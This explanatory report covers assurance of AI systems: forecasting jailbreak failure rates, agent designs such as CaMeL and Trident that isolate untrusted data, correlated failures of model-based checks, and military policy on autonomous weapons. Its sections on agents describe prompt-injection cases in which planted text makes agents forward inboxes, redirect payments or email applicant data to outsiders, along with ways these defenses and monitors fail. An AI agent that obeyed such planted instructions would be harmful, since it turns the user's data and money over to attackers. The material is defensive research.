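The method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. A straight line in these units means that −ln *p* shrinks as a power of *n*, where *p* is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst of *n* queries. Suppose this chance is 10⁻⁸ for the worst of 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries halves the exponent, so the forecast is 10⁻², or 1%, for the worst of 10,000 and 10⁻¹, or 10%, for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries might well find no failures, although failures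 would be common for the worst query in a larger deployment.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed badly. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. When based on 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

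Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team predicted whether the worst query would produce a harmful answer more than half the time, and 75% of these predictions were correct.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. Because the split was random, most requests in the second group were probably also rewordings of ones in the first, which makes the test easier than predicting risk in a real deployment.

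Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion in use would require six. They expect the method to work at larger scales but didn't test it there. Nor did they test what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test, as they would if an attacker changed tactics after each refusal.

The table compares the methods. "Lowest rate" means the lowest failure rate that each method can support in practice.

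| Method | What it limits or estimates | Main assumptions | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean trials and the rule of three | Upper limit on the average failure rate | Independent trials, same conditions as in use, unchanged system, correct grading | About 3/*n*, or one in a million after three million trials |
| Extrapolation from bug fixes | Estimate of the current average failure rate | Past improvement continues, fixes add no new faults | Not far below rates already observed |
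| Conservative Bayesian inference | Upper limit on the average failure rate | As for clean trials, plus a justified prior belief | Never below the developer's target |
| Red-teaming | Lower limit on the share of vulnerable cases | Successful attacks are real and fit the threat model | None, since it gives no upper limit |
| Certificates | Upper limit on the share of vulnerable cases | Changes stay within the stated limit, proof software is correct | The share of cases without a certificate, often tens of percent |
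| Importance sampling | Estimate of the failure rate for one query | Access to weights, reliable judge, unsafe version fails in similar ways | About one in 10,000 with direct checks, lower without them |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Estimate of the worst failure rate among many queries | Same kind of queries in use, regular pattern among the worst ones | No fixed minimum; tested up to about 1,000 times the sample size |

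## System designs that limit what an error can do

Neither tests nor proofs can yet show that a language model will resist every planted instruction, or that a camera system will never mistake a bag of chips for a gun. Designers can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and design the system to limit the damage. For agents, *Kairos* (2026) describes this approach as treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing rules in the system around it. Similarly, a household fuse can keep a faulty toaster from starting a fire, even though it doesn't make the toaster more reliable.

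### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

The best-known design of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's idea of dividing the work between one language model that plans and another that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues describe how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Maria.

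1. The planning model receives the user's request and a list of tools, but no emails, files or web pages. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarized and sends the summary to Maria.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a summary.
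4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the notes are private and Maria has no right to read them, it blocks the email.

Suppose the notes contain a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. It may cause the quarantined model to write a strange summary, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no step that forwards the inbox. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this guarantee *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new step. The guarantee holds however badly the quarantined model behaves, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the user's request is trustworthy.

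### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Trident* (2026), a paper that also presents a newer design of the same name, retested CaMeL and found a much larger gap. CaMeL completed 42% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while undefended agents completed 83% and 87%. No attack on CaMeL succeeded in the retest.

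The policy checks may explain part of the difference, because in the retest a blocked call ended the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that turning on these checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

CaMeL has the most trouble with requests such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for", because the planning model has to write the program before the email is read. *Trident* includes ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted text. CaMeL completed only 7% to 9% of them.

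Control-flow integrity also doesn't protect against false data. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice and an attacker has changed the account number, the program stays the same but the money goes to the attacker, unless a policy prevents it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested such attacks, some of which imitated the marks that separate records. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time against CaMeL without policies.

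Switching on CaMeL's normal policies lowered the attack success rate only to 23.1%. When the quarantined model extracted untrusted values, the software failed to keep them marked as untrusted, so the checks let them through. A stricter mode, which also tracks how untrusted data affects which branch the program takes, stopped every attack. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) rates CaMeL's design as fully enforcing the separation of both instructions and data. That may be a fair rating of the design, but the software a buyer gets can still contain mistakes in how the design was implemented.

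Policies are harder to write for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Software can check the recipient in a command to send an email, but a click at a certain position could mean "Cancel" or "Pay". *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to such agents but notes that this ambiguity makes policy-based protection difficult.

### Newer designs

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. Another put the summary into its request to the third, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details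 to an outside address.

The agents in this demonstration had no data policies, and a rule against outside recipients might have stopped the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues propose sending instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

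Trident is designed to let untrusted text, such as an email, influence a plan without controlling it. One language model plans but never reads untrusted text, a second reads it but has no tools, and a third writes a policy from the user's request before any model opens the email. Ordinary software, called the monitor, checks everything the models produce. The planning model can send the reading model questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether the email contains an invoice, and the monitor counts how many bits of information each answer could carry.

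Suppose an attacker has planted new bank details in the caterer's email. In the paper's example, the policy allows one payment of at most $5,000, to an account in the company's vendor records, so the monitor blocks payment to the attacker's account. The attacker could still inflate the amount, but the company would lose no more than $5,000, and the money would go to a vendor it knows.

*Trident* proves that if untrusted sources can send the planner at most *b* bits, an attacker can choose among at most 2ᵇ courses of action. The median run on ReplanInject used 19 to 26 bits for answers, plus 5 to 10 for signals such as a denied call. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action, so the theorem offers little protection by itself. In the tests, the protection came from keeping raw text away from the planner, enforcing fixed rules that no approval can override, and asking the user about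 anything outside the task's policy.

The table gives results for two of the four models tested. Trident's attack success rates assume that the user approves every request.

| Design and model | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded | Cost per AgentDojo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense, GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% | $0.012 |
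| CaMeL, GPT-4.1 | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0% | $0.034 |
| Trident, GPT-4.1 | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% | $0.119 |
| No defense, Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 58.9% | 12.9% | $0.053 |
| CaMeL, Sonnet 4.5 | 46.4% | 8.8% | 0% | $0.076 |
| Trident, Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 64.4% | 3.4% | $0.144 |

Trident is much more useful than CaMeL on tasks that depend on untrusted text. But across the four models, an AgentDojo task cost roughly 3 to 16 times as much with Trident as with an undefended agent. Under attack, GPT-4.1 completed 57% of AgentDojo tasks without a defense and 64% with Trident. Trident would increase the total number of completed tasks only if attackers interfered with about two thirds of tasks or more. The case for using it therefore depends on how much damage a successful attack can do.

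No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user wrongly approved one in ten of these requests, at most 0.6% of attacks would succeed. Real users may wrongly approve more. An attacker targeted every run, yet only 6% to 9% of approval requests showed the attacker's action. That share would be far smaller in an ordinary office, so users could become as inattentive as reviewers of gun alerts.

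The test used older models because the newest ones resist the benchmark's attacks even without a defense. Stronger models may also lose less usefulness under these restrictions, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found for their own design.

*The LLMbda Calculus* presents a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proves that untrusted inputs cannot affect protected results except through deliberate exceptions. An agent written in the language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. The two successful attacks may be consistent with the proof, since a benchmark may count an outcome as a successful attack even when the theorem doesn't rule it out.

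### When two checks miss the same cases

CaMeL's interpreter runs its check as ordinary code, so text that fools a language model doesn't fool the check. Many systems use a second model as the check instead, and its value depends on whether it fails on different cases from the first. If two checks each miss 1% of errors and fail independently, 0.01% of errors get past both. If the second misses 60% of the errors that the first misses, 0.6% get past both, which is sixty times as many.

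This can happen even if the checks never influence each other. Suppose 2% of images are foggy, and each check misses half of the foggy ones and none of the others. Each then misses 1% of all images. On any foggy image their chances are as separate as two coin tosses, yet both miss 0.5% of all images, or fifty times more than independence would predict. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which comes from older work on software reliability:

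> chance that both fail = average failure rate of the first × average failure rate of the second + covariance

The *covariance* measures how strongly the two tend to fail on the same inputs. In the fog example, the product contributes 0.01% and the covariance contributes the other 0.49%.

Ghanem also proposes measuring the problem by comparing how often the checker misses the first system's errors with how often it misses errors that a tester planted independently. If it misses 30% of the first system's errors and 5% of the planted ones, the two systems fail together six times as often as they would if they were independent.

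Language models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set with more answer options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails when the first one does, which these percentages don't show. A gun detector gives a yes-or-no answer, so two detectors that are both wrong always agree. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives a better idea of how often models fail together. All 37 models tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. Independent errors would produce that many shared failures only if each model were wrong about 89% of the time, which is hardly better than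 guessing among ten options. The answer key may have been wrong for some of those questions.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A buyer who pairs the two best models on the market may therefore find that their errors overlap more than expected. Using a model to grade other models has the same weakness, because the grader tends to accept mistakes it would make itself.

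Ghanem argues that shared suppliers undermine the usual safeguards. Standards often rely on a separate organization to check software, but two organizations that license the same model share its blind spots. An attack that works on one customer may work on thousands. Switching vendors helps only partly, because different vendors train on much of the same public data. Ghanem notes that nobody has directly measured how far models that write, defend and test the same software fail together.

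A different kind of check is usually better than another model. A metal detector also gives false alarms, but lighting and the shape of a bag don't cause them. The result of the check also has to reach the people who are about to act, and at Kenwood the cancellation didn't reach them in time.

People's reports can be correlated too. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was close, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. The intercepts had probably led everyone to expect an enemy, so the later reports added less evidence than they seemed to.

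### Limits on where and how fast a system may act

Ramos believes that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have helped, but that a machine should not decide to kill in close combat. The story is better evidence that close combat is difficult than that human judgment is reliable there. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. But an open sky isn't safe either, as the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado showed.

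Limiting where and when a system operates reduces brittleness by keeping the conditions of use closer to those of the tests. Driverless taxi companies confine their cars to areas they have mapped and may suspend service in severe weather. The limit only works if the system can tell when it has left the permitted conditions. A car can easily check whether it is inside a mapped area, but a model that performs poorly in fog may also fail to detect it.

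Speed limits give other safeguards time to work. A warehouse vehicle that brakes at 3 meters per second squared needs 2.7 meters to stop from 4 meters per second, but only 0.7 meters from 2 meters per second. Suppose its camera misses a worker, and a simple laser scanner detects the worker 1.5 meters away. If the brakes respond at once, the vehicle stops in time only at the lower speed.

The equivalents for software agents are delays and caps. Railway's waiting period before a deletion becomes final would have made the PocketOS error easy to reverse. A cap has to cover the total as well as each action, since an agent limited to $5,000 per payment could still make twenty payments. Trident's policies therefore count calls and keep a record of earlier ones.

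Ghanem suggests setting a system's degree of autonomy by five criteria: how serious the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how quickly the system must act, how easily someone can verify the result, and how exposed the system is to attackers. By these criteria, finding flaws in a copy of a program suits an autonomous system. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. A missed flaw did no damage, and testers could check each patch before using it.

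Limits on a military system can cover its area of operation, the length of its mission and the number of targets. A rule that a person must approve each attack is harder to maintain, because an enemy can jam the radio link. Jamming is one of the main reasons armed forces want autonomous drones. Limits stored on board don't need a link, but a limit on area depends on navigation signals, which an enemy can also jam or fake.

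Delay can save lives or cause deaths. A Patriot crew that waits for a second opinion may avoid shooting down a friendly aircraft, but it may also let a real missile through. Stopping a system can also be dangerous. A warehouse vehicle can stop while someone investigates, but an aircraft in flight can't, and a ship that switches off its missile defense during an attack may sink.

Safeguards also add parts that can fail, as the tracking error in CaMeL shows. *Trident*'s proofs apply to a mathematical model of its monitor, and separate software checks cover selected parts of the actual code. The proofs also assume that the tools correctly report who sent an email and that an administrator has written sensible rules. These requirements are fewer and more familiar than those for getting a language model's behavior right, but they still need maintenance.

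### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (*DoDD 3000.09*), issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack.

The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic tests during development and in operational conditions. Testers must have sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get input from the operator. Developers must retest a system after changing it. These requirements cover brittleness, adversarial vulnerability and operating limits,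 but the directive sets no maximum failure rate.

The 2012 version said that testing should "ensure" these things. Paul Scharre, in a commentary for CNAS (2023), called the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But without a numerical threshold, two officials can disagree about whether the same test results are sufficient.

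Some autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that officials can waive this review for urgent military need, and that as of 2019 no weapon had been required to undergo it. Congress has since passed a law, summarized in the AGORA database of AI legislation, that requires the Pentagon to report any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason.

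The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and no replacement seems to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version probably still applies.

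The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and robust, including outside their intended conditions. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system the armed forces depend on. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon had already taken coercive action against one supplier, Anthropic, early in the year after the company refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

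A Department of Defense guidebook (2026) recommends deliberate test attacks, continuous testing and *runtime assurance*, in which a simple system takes over if the more complex system it monitors leaves safe limits during use. Runtime assurance is the military counterpart of CaMeL's interpreter and the simple backup systems in driverless cars.

DARPA has also worked on making the models harder to fool through its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, which began in 2019. The program set out to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defenses against broad classes of attack, and build realistic tests. Its best-known public products are testing tools: a testbed called Armory, support for an open-source library of attacks and defenses, and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in real scenes. These make weak defenses easier to expose,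 but GARD did not produce a general guarantee of robustness.

DARPA's newer SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) focuses on testing complete military systems by attacking them. It aims to build a red team that combines manipulated model inputs with physical, electronic and cyber attacks under battlefield conditions. This should reveal weaknesses that tests on image files miss. The findings about weapons in service will probably stay secret.

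### Agreements between states

Even a well-designed drone may occasionally stray across a border, and the damage then depends partly on how the other country interprets the crossing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, a forum in which countries would share information about how they deploy military systems that use machine learning. His model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their navies also met every year to discuss incidents.

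Horowitz presents the agreement only as a possibility, and suggests building it on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea. Existing commitments are less specific. Sixty countries have endorsed a nonbinding political declaration on responsible military use of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

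An incidents agreement could give a government a way to explain an accident before the other side retaliates, though it would not make any model more reliable. A record of earlier explanations might make the next one easier to believe. But a government could also pass off a deliberate probe as a malfunction. A naval officer can see whether a ship turned too late, while the evidence of why a drone took a wrong turn may exist only in software logs that its owner would be reluctant to show a rival.
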